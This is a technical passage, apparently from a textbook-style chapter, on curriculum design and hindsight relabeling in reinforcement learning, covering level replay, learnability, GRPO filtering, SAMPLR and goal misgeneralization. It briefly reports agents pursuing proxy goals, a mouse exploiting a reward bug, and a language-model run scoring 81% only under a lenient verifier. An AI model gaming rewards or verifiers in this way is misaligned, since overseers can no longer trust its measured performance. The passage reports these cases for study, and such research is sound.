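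Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and then evaluated them on new ones. Level replay significantly improved performance on new levels in 10 of the games. It also significantly narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones in 7 games. TSCL, a rival method that measures learning progress by the slope of recent returns, did so in only 2 and widened the gap in some others. Learning progress was therefore the weaker score in practice, although *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) had called expected learning progress the ideal criterion. That paper used prediction error instead, to choose stored steps rather than levels, and described it as a stand-in that can be a poor estimate.

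### Testing the regret estimates

Later versions of level replay used scores intended to approximate regret. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the agent did better than predicted. MaxMC subtracts the predicted return from the agent's highest return so far on the level. Both are reasonable in theory. If an agent correctly predicts its success rate p on a one-step pass/fail task, its positive error is 1 − p when it succeeds, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p), which is exactly the learnability score. MaxMC is 1 − p after the agent's first success.

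Real agents predict their own success less well. Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator where a wheeled robot must reach a goal using laser distance readings, without seeing the whole map. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it ranked solved levels alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little to predict its own success.

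As a result, agents mostly practised what they already knew. Rutherford and colleagues examined the levels stored for training by level replay and by ACCEL, a related method that makes small changes to high-scoring levels. These levels had an average learnability of between 0.01 and 0.02, out of a possible 0.25, and the agents' average success rate on them was between 84% and 97%. Randomly drawn levels also had an average learnability of 0.01, so by this measure the two methods were hardly better than random selection.

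An alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success rates directly. In the robot experiments, it drew 5,000 random levels and ran the current policy on all of them without training. It kept the 100 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and trained on those for 50 updates before drawing again. The chosen levels had an average learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%.

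Rutherford and colleagues compared the resulting policies on 10,000 new solvable levels. They found the levels each policy did worst on and ran the policy on those again, so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count. Sampling for Learnability did better on the hardest levels than level replay, ACCEL and training on random levels, although the average over all levels was similar for every method. With four robots at once, it beat the other methods on both random and hand-designed maps. In Minigrid, a simpler maze game, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability again did better on the worst cases.

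Scoring levels by failure rate, 1 − p, after removing every unsolvable level was the only method that matched Sampling for Learnability in the single-robot tests. Without the removal it performed poorly, because unsolvable levels have the highest failure rates. So regret is a good guide when it can be computed, and the problem is with the estimates of it. The older methods also improved when they used learnability as the score, which supports the same conclusion.

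Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping levels the agent always or never solves. Giving all other levels an equal score worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the older methods. Moving the formula's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, while moving it to 0.99 worked badly. Favouring rarely solved levels worked well in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a game with changing rules, and favouring nearly mastered levels did the reverse. This makes p(1 − p) a safe choice for scoring the levels that remain.

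The extra test runs added little time for a single robot because the simulator could run thousands of levels in parallel. Training one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL, though training four took about 25 hours, compared with 18. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, testing 5,000 levels to find 100 could take longer than the training. JaxNav's reward was also shaped, with small bonuses for getting closer to the goal and penalties for going near obstacles, so these experiments show that the choice of levels matters but don't show that it can replace shaping.

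Researchers haven't settled on one score since. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes learnability as a prevailing alternative to regret. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret as the target and seeks a better approximation of it, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses prioritized level replay, with a score based on prediction error. Salt and Gallagher estimate the probability of reaching each goal and choose goals from a middle range. On a simple motor-control task, agents reached 90% of test goals both with their method and with evenly spread training goals, but with their method they did so in all three of the best runs reported.

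### Dropping all-right and all-wrong answers

Developers of language models arrived at a similar rule from the training algorithm. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a verifier marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO compares each mark with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. The last column of the table above gives the share of groups that are not silent when each group has 8 answers. If k of G answers are right, the variance of the marks is (k/G)(1 − k/G), which is the learnability score with the measured success rate in place of p.

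*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, a filter that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps generating answers until the batch is full of mixed groups. Otherwise, the useful part of each batch shrinks as the model improves, because more groups come out all correct. Training with the filter reached the same performance faster. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to models that use search tools.

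This saves updates but not attempts. As *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates, the expected number of answers needed to get at least one right and one wrong is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

That is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The same paper warns that the training steps researchers report with dynamic sampling leave out the discarded answers, so the number of sampling steps can be, for example, five times as high. *Where Groups Split* (2026) tries to avoid this waste by predicting which problems will produce mixed groups before the model answers them. This worked better than sampling problems evenly in maths and logic for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

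The filter also changes what the model learns from hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that when p is below 0.5, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. With p = 0.1 and groups of 8, a right answer almost always shares its group with a wrong one, so the filter hardly changes the push towards right answers. A wrong answer shares its group with a right one only 52% of the time, so removing the all-wrong groups nearly doubles the average push away from wrong answers. The model then mostly learns to avoid the particular mistakes it made, which is a slow way to find the right answer when there are many possible mistakes.

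*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with two ways of picking problems from the same candidates: using a learned critic to filter for a chosen predicted success rate, and picking at random. Random picking produced the same mix of groups as ordinary GRPO, and the paper concludes that the share of mixed groups doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Choosing the right problems also can't correct a verifier that accepts the wrong format. In a preregistered follow-up with twelve new runs per method, one filtered run stopped putting its answers in the required box late in training. It scored 81% with the default verifier and 0.4% with a strict one.

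### How a score can mislead

Small samples make mastered tasks look useful. Suppose the agent solves 90% of the candidate tasks 99% of the time and the other 10% half the time. In 8 attempts, each mastered task has about an 8% chance of at least one failure. Because there are so many of these tasks, they make up about 41% of the tasks with both successes and failures. Small samples can also make hard tasks look impossible. If the agent solves a task 10% of the time, all 8 attempts will fail 43% of the time, and the algorithm may drop a task that the agent was just beginning to solve. More attempts per task reduce both errors, as does testing a task again before rejecting it.

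Learning progress is noisier, because it is the difference between two estimates. If the true success rate stays at 0.5 and the algorithm measures it twice with 8 attempts each, the two results differ by 0.20 on average. With 100 attempts each, the average difference is still nearly 0.06. So a task on which the agent is slowly improving can easily score lower than one on which it isn't improving.

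Other errors remain however many attempts the algorithm makes. In one such case, the agent calls heads or tails and a machine then tosses a fair coin. The agent succeeds half the time whatever it does, so the task's learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible, although the agent learns nothing. Groups of 8 attempts have mixed results 99% of the time, so dynamic sampling also keeps the task. An agent that correctly predicts a 50% chance has a prediction error of 0.5 on every toss, so level replay ranks the task highly too. PAIRED estimates a regret of about 0.5, because in 8 attempts the antagonist's best result is almost certainly 1 and the protagonist's average is about 0.5. The true regret is 0, since no policy can succeed more than half the time. A milder version of this problem is common in language-model training. If a model can only guess at a multiple-choice question with four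 options, its success rate is 25% and the question's learnability is 0.19.

Even exact regret fails when an agent must guess which side of a coin is up after it has landed under a cup. The best policy for that particular coin always names the right side, but an agent that can't see the coin is right only half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem regret stagnation, in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret above some level, so it no longer indicates what the agent can learn.

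Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with a pass/fail result. If the agent can also observe everything relevant, a mixed record can only come from its own choices, and better choices would fix it. On other tasks, the agent may be unable to improve a mixed record. The symptom is a task that stays near the top of the ranking for a long time while its success rate doesn't change. True regret is 0 on the coin toss, but an algorithm can rarely compute it. Of the scores it can estimate from attempts, only learning progress falls to 0 on the coin toss, and only when measured over enough attempts. Salt and Gallagher offer a score that adds learnability, learning progress and novelty, but the coin toss still gets full points for learnability in that sum. Multiplying learnability by learning progress would remove those points, but it would also drop tasks on which the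 agent has only temporarily stopped improving, so the algorithm should try those again later.

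## How a curriculum can change the behaviour it teaches

A curriculum changes how often the agent encounters each situation, and a policy's average reward depends on those frequencies. The policy with the highest average reward in training may therefore not have the highest average reward in the real task.

### Slow driving on dry roads

Suppose some roads have black ice that a self-driving car can't see. With invented numbers, driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. If a fraction q of roads is icy, fast driving earns on average

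10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

This is more than 4 only if q is below 0.1. If 5% of real roads are icy, fast driving averages 7, so the car should drive fast. If a curriculum raises the share of icy roads to 50% because the car has the most to learn there, fast driving averages −20 and the car learns to drive slowly. On real roads, it then scores 3 points less per trip than it would by driving fast. The reward is correct and the car has found the best policy for its training roads, so more training on the same mix won't help.

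Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use icy roads to introduce this problem, which they call *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. (Covariate shift is a statistical term for a difference between the inputs in training and in use.) Let θ stand for the facts that vary between levels, such as where the ice is, and let τ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The value of a policy π after that history is an average over the possible facts:

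V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ)

By Bayes' rule, P(θ | τ) is proportional to P(θ) P(τ | θ), where P(θ) is how often θ occurs. A curriculum changes P(θ), and therefore P(θ | τ). This does harm when, for some history τ, it changes which policy has the highest value.

A curriculum can't change the behaviour it teaches if two conditions hold. The first is that the history determines θ. One term in the sum then has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, however common that value of θ was to begin with. For example, if the car can detect ice, the best policy is to drive slowly on icy roads and fast on dry ones, whether 5% or 50% of roads are icy.

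The second condition is *shared support*, which means that every situation in the real task also occurs in the curriculum. If the curriculum contains no icy roads, the agent never learns how to drive on them, even if it can see the ice. A filter that drops tasks the agent always fails could accidentally violate this condition.

A curriculum can still change an agent's behaviour when the agent has partial information about the conditions it faces. Suppose a sensor gives a warning on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When it gives no warning, the chance of ice is about 1% if 5% of roads are icy, but 18% if half of them are. An agent trained with half the roads icy therefore still drives slowly when there is no warning.

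Jiang and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise for goals in goal-conditioned learning, because the agent observes its goal. Goal GAN, for example, can propose some goals more often than others without changing the best way to reach any of them.

### Keeping hidden facts at their true frequency

The simplest fix is to let the curriculum control only what the agent can see, and to sample the hidden facts at their true frequency. For example, the algorithm could choose roads with sharp bends, but 5% of them would be icy whatever it chose. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*.

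The test used a game where the agent goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always eating the apple therefore averages 2.1, and always eating the banana averages 3.

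Prioritized level replay, which favours levels with high estimated regret, did worst. It kept changing how often the apple was correct, so the agent never settled on a fruit. Training on random levels kept each fruit correct at its true frequency, but the agent's average return levelled off at about 1 because it struggled to get through the rooms. Level replay with naive grounding made the rooms gradually harder while the apple stayed correct 70% of the time. The agent solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

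Naive grounding works well here because the correct fruit matters only at the last step. Ice, by contrast, affects a car along the whole road, and a driver who rarely meets it gets little practice in handling it. Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) to provide that practice without making the driver too cautious.

1. Level replay picks a track, which may have much more ice than usual, and the agent drives on it.

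2. At each step, a belief model calculates how much ice to expect ahead, given the true frequency of ice and what the agent has met so far.

3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first and redraws the ice ahead to match that belief.

4. The second simulator carries out the agent's action. The agent learns from the resulting reward and next state, which together make up a *fictitious transition*.

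In the racing experiment, the share of icy tiles on a track followed a Beta(1, 15) distribution, whose mean is 1/16, or about 6%. Once the agent has seen *a* icy tiles and *b* dry ones, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is (1 + *a*)/(16 + *a* + *b*). An agent that has found ice on 4 of the first 10 tiles should expect it on 5/26, or about 19%, of the others. SAMPLR can put the agent on very icy tracks, where it practises driving after several patches of ice, but at the start of each track the agent still learns as if ice were rare.

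The agents trained for 5 million steps and then drove on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks. They couldn't see the ice, and on an icy tile they could neither accelerate nor brake. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Training method | True ice distribution | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 | −131 |
| Level replay | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 | −151 |
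| Level replay with naive grounding | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 | −139 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 | −111 |

With the true distribution of ice, SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding, so the extra practice on ice hadn't made its drivers too cautious. It also did significantly better than the other methods when at least 40% of the tiles were icy.

Ordinary level replay showed the agent less ice than random selection did, so too much ice can't explain why it did worst in every column. It probably showed less ice because returns are higher on dry tracks and its regret estimates grow with returns. Designers may therefore be unable to predict whether a curriculum will make a hidden fact more or less common in training, but they can record how often the fact occurs and compare that with its true frequency.

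SAMPLR requires a simulator that can reset to any state, and the true frequencies of the hidden facts or at least an estimate from samples. In the racing experiment, the belief model was exact and the second simulator was a perfect copy, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a learned belief model.

### When rare situations reveal the goal

Keeping each kind of training level at its true frequency can also go wrong. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns nearly the maximum reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in later mazes, the same mouse will run to an empty corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies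 how the choice of training levels affects it.

A true goal, such as reaching the cheese, can differ from a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. An agent's behaviour on C-distinguishing levels can reveal which goal it has learned. These levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

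Let V(π; Λ) be the average true return of policy π on a distribution of levels Λ, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and has

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

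The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. For example, suppose α and ε are both 1%, every deployment level is distinguishing, and C is 0.9. A policy can then come within 1% of the best training return and still lose more than 0.9 out of a possible 1 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not show that training will find it.

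Their other main theorem concerns *minimax regret*. Instead of a fixed distribution of levels, an adversary picks the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to minimise that regret. Let G(π; Λ) be the average regret. If a policy is within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, so that

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

then, for any deployment distribution over levels the adversary could have chosen,

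V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

This holds because an agent that can see the whole level could act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, so its average regret on any mix of levels is also at most ε. The share α no longer matters, because the adversary can choose distinguishing levels at any frequency. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every distribution is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret.

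The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything, as the icy road shows. Driving fast on ice earns −50 instead of 4, a regret of 54, while driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 6. An agent that drives fast one time in ten has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 5.4. When 5% of roads are icy, that agent averages only 4.3, while one that always drives fast averages 7.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such cases, in which the tolerance increases from ε to ε + g. Here g is the lowest possible worst-case regret minus the lowest possible regret in deployment. On the icy road, g is 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.7, which is the amount the cautious agent loses. Minimax regret can therefore teach the mouse to look for visible cheese, but without a correction like SAMPLR's it can also teach the car to drive too slowly because the car can't see whether the road is icy.

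### Testing regret-based training in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated mazes. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most of its training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

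Agents trained on random levels needed about 10% of those levels to be distinguishing ones to learn the right goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. With smaller shares, they still did well on ordinary levels but reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they could find their way but had learned the wrong goal.

When 1% of corner-maze levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese, while training on random levels still produced mice that went to the corner. The regret-based methods succeeded because they selected distinguishing levels much more often than 1% of the time. The best combination was ACCEL, which edits high-regret levels, and exact regret, which was calculated using an algorithm that solved each maze. This combination was robust in all three mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 generated levels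 was distinguishing.

Longer training on random levels helped a little. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually learned the right goal after more than 200 million steps. This fits the theorem on average return, since more training lowers ε towards α. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of training on random levels helped less than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

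Regret-based training also failed when there were no distinguishing levels to select. ACCEL's standard edits couldn't create any, because they moved the walls or the mouse but not the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL learned the right goal even without any distinguishing levels to start from. Some trained mice also missed the cheese when it was in particular positions.

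Another failure came from estimating regret. Without a maze solver, the algorithm used an estimate similar to MaxMC, based on the agent's highest return so far on each level. In the chest maze, agents rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

Learnability probably has the same weakness, since it is 0 on any level where the mouse never finds the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in this context. They tried selecting the levels with the lowest returns, but this failed badly. In the corner maze, usually about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, and the agents did poorly even on ordinary levels.

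All of this depends on the reward being correct in the rare situations that training emphasises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because designers are more likely to get the reward wrong in unusual cases. Suppose that in a few mazes, a bug rewards the mouse for touching a wall next to the cheese. A mouse that goes the long way round to the cheese has regret on those mazes, because touching the wall would bring the reward sooner. Regret-based training would then select those mazes more often until the mouse learned to use the bug, whereas training on randomly chosen mazes might hardly ever include them.

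### Finishing on the real distribution

One remedy for a distorted curriculum is to end training on the real task, with every hidden fact at its true frequency. The reward then favours the right behaviour, but the agent starts this final stage with the habits it learned earlier.

Suppose the agent finishes the curriculum driving slowly on 99% of trips, then trains with ice on 5% of trips. Driving fast is now better by 3 points on average, but the agent rarely tries it. If a single number sets the probability of driving fast through a logistic function, the policy gradient is about 25 times smaller than for an agent that drives fast half the time. The results are also noisy, since a fast trip earns either 10 or −50. It takes about 76 fast trips for an advantage of 3 to equal two standard errors, which means about 7,600 trips in total if one in 100 is fast. The last stage therefore has to be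 long enough, and the agent has to explore enough, to undo the habit.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that deep reinforcement learning agents tend to overfit their early experience and then learn poorly from later experience. In an extreme test, they collected 100 steps of data from a simulated four-legged robot, updated the agent 100,000 times on that data, and resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

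In one experiment, an agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent with fresh networks learned quickly from the same stored experience. The data were therefore good enough, and the problem was in the old agent's networks. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later research has moved from explaining such failures by early overfitting to explaining them by measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

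As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. This raised typical scores by 26% on a set of Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two algorithms on simulated control tasks. Deleting the stored experience as well made performance much worse. Resets therefore suit off-policy learners, which can relearn from past successes. An on-policy learner with a sparse reward could lose everything the curriculum had taught it and have to wait for a first success again.

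Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents keep an earlier goal after training on a new one. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object didn't share them.

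Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises those values only until the current goal is attractive enough. Suppose all features start at 0, the agent learns them equally fast, and a goal needs a total value of 4. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 2, so training adds 1 to black and 1 to cross. The agent now values red at 2 and black at 1, so it would prefer a red ring to a black one, although its most recent goal was black.

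The real agents showed the same pattern. When two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, and reversing the order of the goals could change their preferences significantly. But a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation. A version that considered only the last stage did worse. The agents were small, and each sequence of goals had only one training run.

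Something similar may happen in language models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that what a model learns in pretraining limits what it explores in later reinforcement learning, so the model neglects hard or rare examples. The paper studies this in a toy image-classification task and hypothesizes that it extends to language models' reasoning.

The last stage of training can therefore correct behaviour in the situations it often includes, but goals learned earlier may still determine what the agent does elsewhere. If only 1% of real mazes have cheese away from the corner, finishing on real mazes does little to help the mouse learn or keep the right goal. Designers can keep extra mazes with cheese away from the corner in the last stage without changing the best policy, because the mouse can see the cheese. They should also test the mouse on these mazes separately, since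 a mouse that fails all of them could still succeed in 99% of real mazes.

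## Relabeling failed attempts with the goals they reached

Hindsight relabeling changes what an agent learns from its attempts after it has made them, whereas a curriculum changes which tasks it attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned something about hitting that spot. Their method, *hindsight experience replay*, lets an agent learn from its failures in the same way.

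### The procedure

The agent needs a goal-conditioned policy. Its designers need a test f_g(s), which is 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise, and a map m that gives, for any state s, a goal m(s) that s satisfies. Training then repeats five steps.

1. Give the agent a starting state and a goal g, and let it act, with some added randomness, until the episode ends.

2. Save every step in a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience. Each record contains the state, the goal, the action, the reward and the next state.

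3. Pick one or more goals that the agent did reach. The simplest choice is m(s_T), the goal that the final state s_T satisfies.

4. For each new goal g′, save another copy of every step, with g′ in place of g and the reward recalculated. The reward is 0 if the next state satisfies g′ and −1 otherwise.

5. Draw random records from the buffer and update the value function. Q-learning, for example, moves Q(s, a, g) towards r_g + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where g is whichever goal the record contains.

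The relabeled copies are accurate because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses. A push that moves a box 10 cm does so whatever the agent's goal was. But the actions came from a policy pursuing g rather than g′, so the method needs an off-policy learner.

In the 20-choice lock, let goal g mean making g correct choices in a row, so that opening the lock is goal 20. An attempt that fails at choice 4 has reached goal 3. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the two sets of records look like this:

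| Choice | Correct? | Reward for goal 20 | Reward for goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 0 | Not needed, as goal 3 is already complete |

The agent now has a success to learn from, but only at goal 3. To open the lock, it has to apply what it learned about goal 3 to goal 20. A learner with a separate table of values for each goal can't do that, so its values for goal 20 stay at 0 until the lock opens. A neural network that takes the goal as an input probably can, because the correct first choice is the same for every goal and networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

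Suppose this transfer is perfect and one success teaches the agent a choice permanently. On each attempt, the agent repeats the choices it knows and guesses the rest, so it opens the lock after about 21 attempts on average. Practising backwards took 40 attempts and needed a simulator that could start at any choice. Andrychowicz and colleagues call relabeling an implicit curriculum, because the goals the agent reaches get harder as it improves, without anyone controlling where it starts.

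In the published reviews of Andrychowicz and colleagues' paper, one reviewer argued that relabeling mainly suits goals on a continuous scale, where knowing how to reach one goal helps with its neighbours. If the goals are unrelated, learning to reach some of them may help little with the one that matters.

### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on strings of n bits. Each move flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting string into a random target. The reward is −1 after every move that doesn't produce the target.

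DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, could solve this for up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 different strings. With relabeling, it easily solved 50 bits, which allow about 10^15. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of those strings, so this one had to generalize from the strings it produced to targets it had never seen. Bit-flipping is a favourable case for this because the same rule, flipping a bit that differs, works for every target.

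### Moving objects with a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. In pushing, the arm moved a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifted a box to a target in the air, helped by the grasped starts described earlier. The goal was always a position for the object, so the map m returned the object's position.

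The off-policy learner DDPG solved none of the three tasks on its own. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states produced some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabeling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The results are averages over five runs.

A sliding attempt counted as a success if the puck stopped within 20 cm of the target, compared with a margin of 7 cm for the other two tasks. The targets came from a square 60 cm across, so a puck that always stopped in the middle of that square would have succeeded about 35% of the time.

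Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the replay goals:

| Name | Goals added to each step |
|---|---|
| Final | The goal reached at the end of the attempt |
| Future | k random goals reached later in the same attempt |
| Episode | k random goals reached at any time in the same attempt |
| Random | k random goals reached at any time in training |

All the strategies except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. "Future" with k = 4 or 8 did best on every task and was the only one to come close to perfect on sliding. This is probably because a step can't have helped the agent reach a goal it had already reached. Performance was worse with k above 8, because too few records kept their original goal. At k = 4, one record in five has its original goal, while at k = 16 it would be one in 17.

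DDPG with relabeling also did much better than DDPG alone when every episode had the same goal. It learned more slowly than it did with varied goals, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. A reviewer wasn't convinced, because the two experiments tested different goals and the single goal might have been unusually hard.

They then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and failed when the estimates were slightly off. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in 5 of 5. With so few trials, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 12. The results show that the policy can transfer from simulation, but they aren't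 evidence for relabeling in particular, because no other method was tested on the robot.

### Relabeling compared with shaped rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with one that depended on distance. If d is the object's distance from the target before a step and d′ is its distance afterwards, the reward was

λd^p − d′^p

where λ was 0 or 1 and p was 1 or 2. With λ = 0, the agent pays a penalty for every step the object spends away from the target. With λ = 1, it earns reward for bringing the object closer and loses reward for moving it away. DDPG solved none of the three tasks with any of these rewards, either with relabeling or without it. Rescaling the distances, capping the large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help.

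They offer two explanations. First, distance is very different from the success condition, which is whether the object ends up within a certain radius. Second, these rewards punish an agent for moving the box the wrong way. An agent that can't yet control the box can avoid the punishment by never touching it, and some of their agents did this. Florensa and colleagues' four-legged robot stood still under a distance penalty, probably for a similar reason.

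The reviewers thought the comparison was incomplete. One suggested adding a task on which shaping alone works well. Bit-flipping would have qualified, since Andrychowicz and colleagues say a distance-based reward solves it. Another objected that the shaping wasn't potential-based, and that potential-based shaping draws on much the same knowledge as relabeling. To teach a robot to kick a ball into a net, for example, designers would probably need goals for reaching the ball, making contact and aiming. They could also use those goals to define a potential, and nobody had tested which use works better.

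The formula supports the second reviewer. The discount factor was 0.98, so potential-based shaping with a potential of −d^p would add d^p − 0.98d′^p to the sparse reward. The λ = 1 version omits the sparse reward and equals that term minus 0.02d′^p. Leaving aside what happens at the end of an episode, the potential-based term doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The remaining penalty, 0.02d′^p, is one-fiftieth of the penalty in the λ = 0 version, so both versions favour the same policies.

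The experiment therefore shows that distance was a poor substitute for success on these tasks, but not how relabeling compares with potential-based shaping added to the sparse reward.

### Relabeling for on-policy learners

A policy-gradient method can't simply reuse a relabeled attempt, because it assumes that the current policy chose the actions for the goal in the record. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to attempts that would have been likelier under the new goal. The weight on a reward is a product over all the actions that came before it:

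w = Π_k π(a_k | s_k, g′) / π(a_k | s_k, g)

Each factor is the probability of the action under the new goal g′ divided by its probability under the original goal g. An untrained policy gives each action a similar probability under every goal, so the weights start near 1. The weights spread out as the policy learns to distinguish goals. If each action is 1.2 times as likely under the new goal, the weight is 1.7 after 3 actions and 38 after 20. If each is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.01 after 20 actions. With weights this far apart, a few attempts can dominate the update.

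Rauber and colleagues found that learning with these raw weights was unstable, probably for this reason. Dividing each weight by the total across the batch worked better, though it introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows. The calculation stays manageable because only goals the agent reached during an attempt contribute reward.

The reported gains in sample efficiency are large on a range of sparse-reward tasks. Ordinary policy gradients also learned excellent policies for 8-bit strings, but there are only 256 such strings, so chance successes are fairly common.

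### Finding the task that an attempt suits best

Relabeling with the goal reached is simple when every task is to reach a place. Other tasks might reward speed, or a mixture of things. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat relabeling as a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. They assign task ψ to a recorded attempt τ with probability

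q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how often the task comes up, R_ψ(τ) is the total reward that the attempt would earn on it, and log Z(ψ) corrects for how easily the task pays out.

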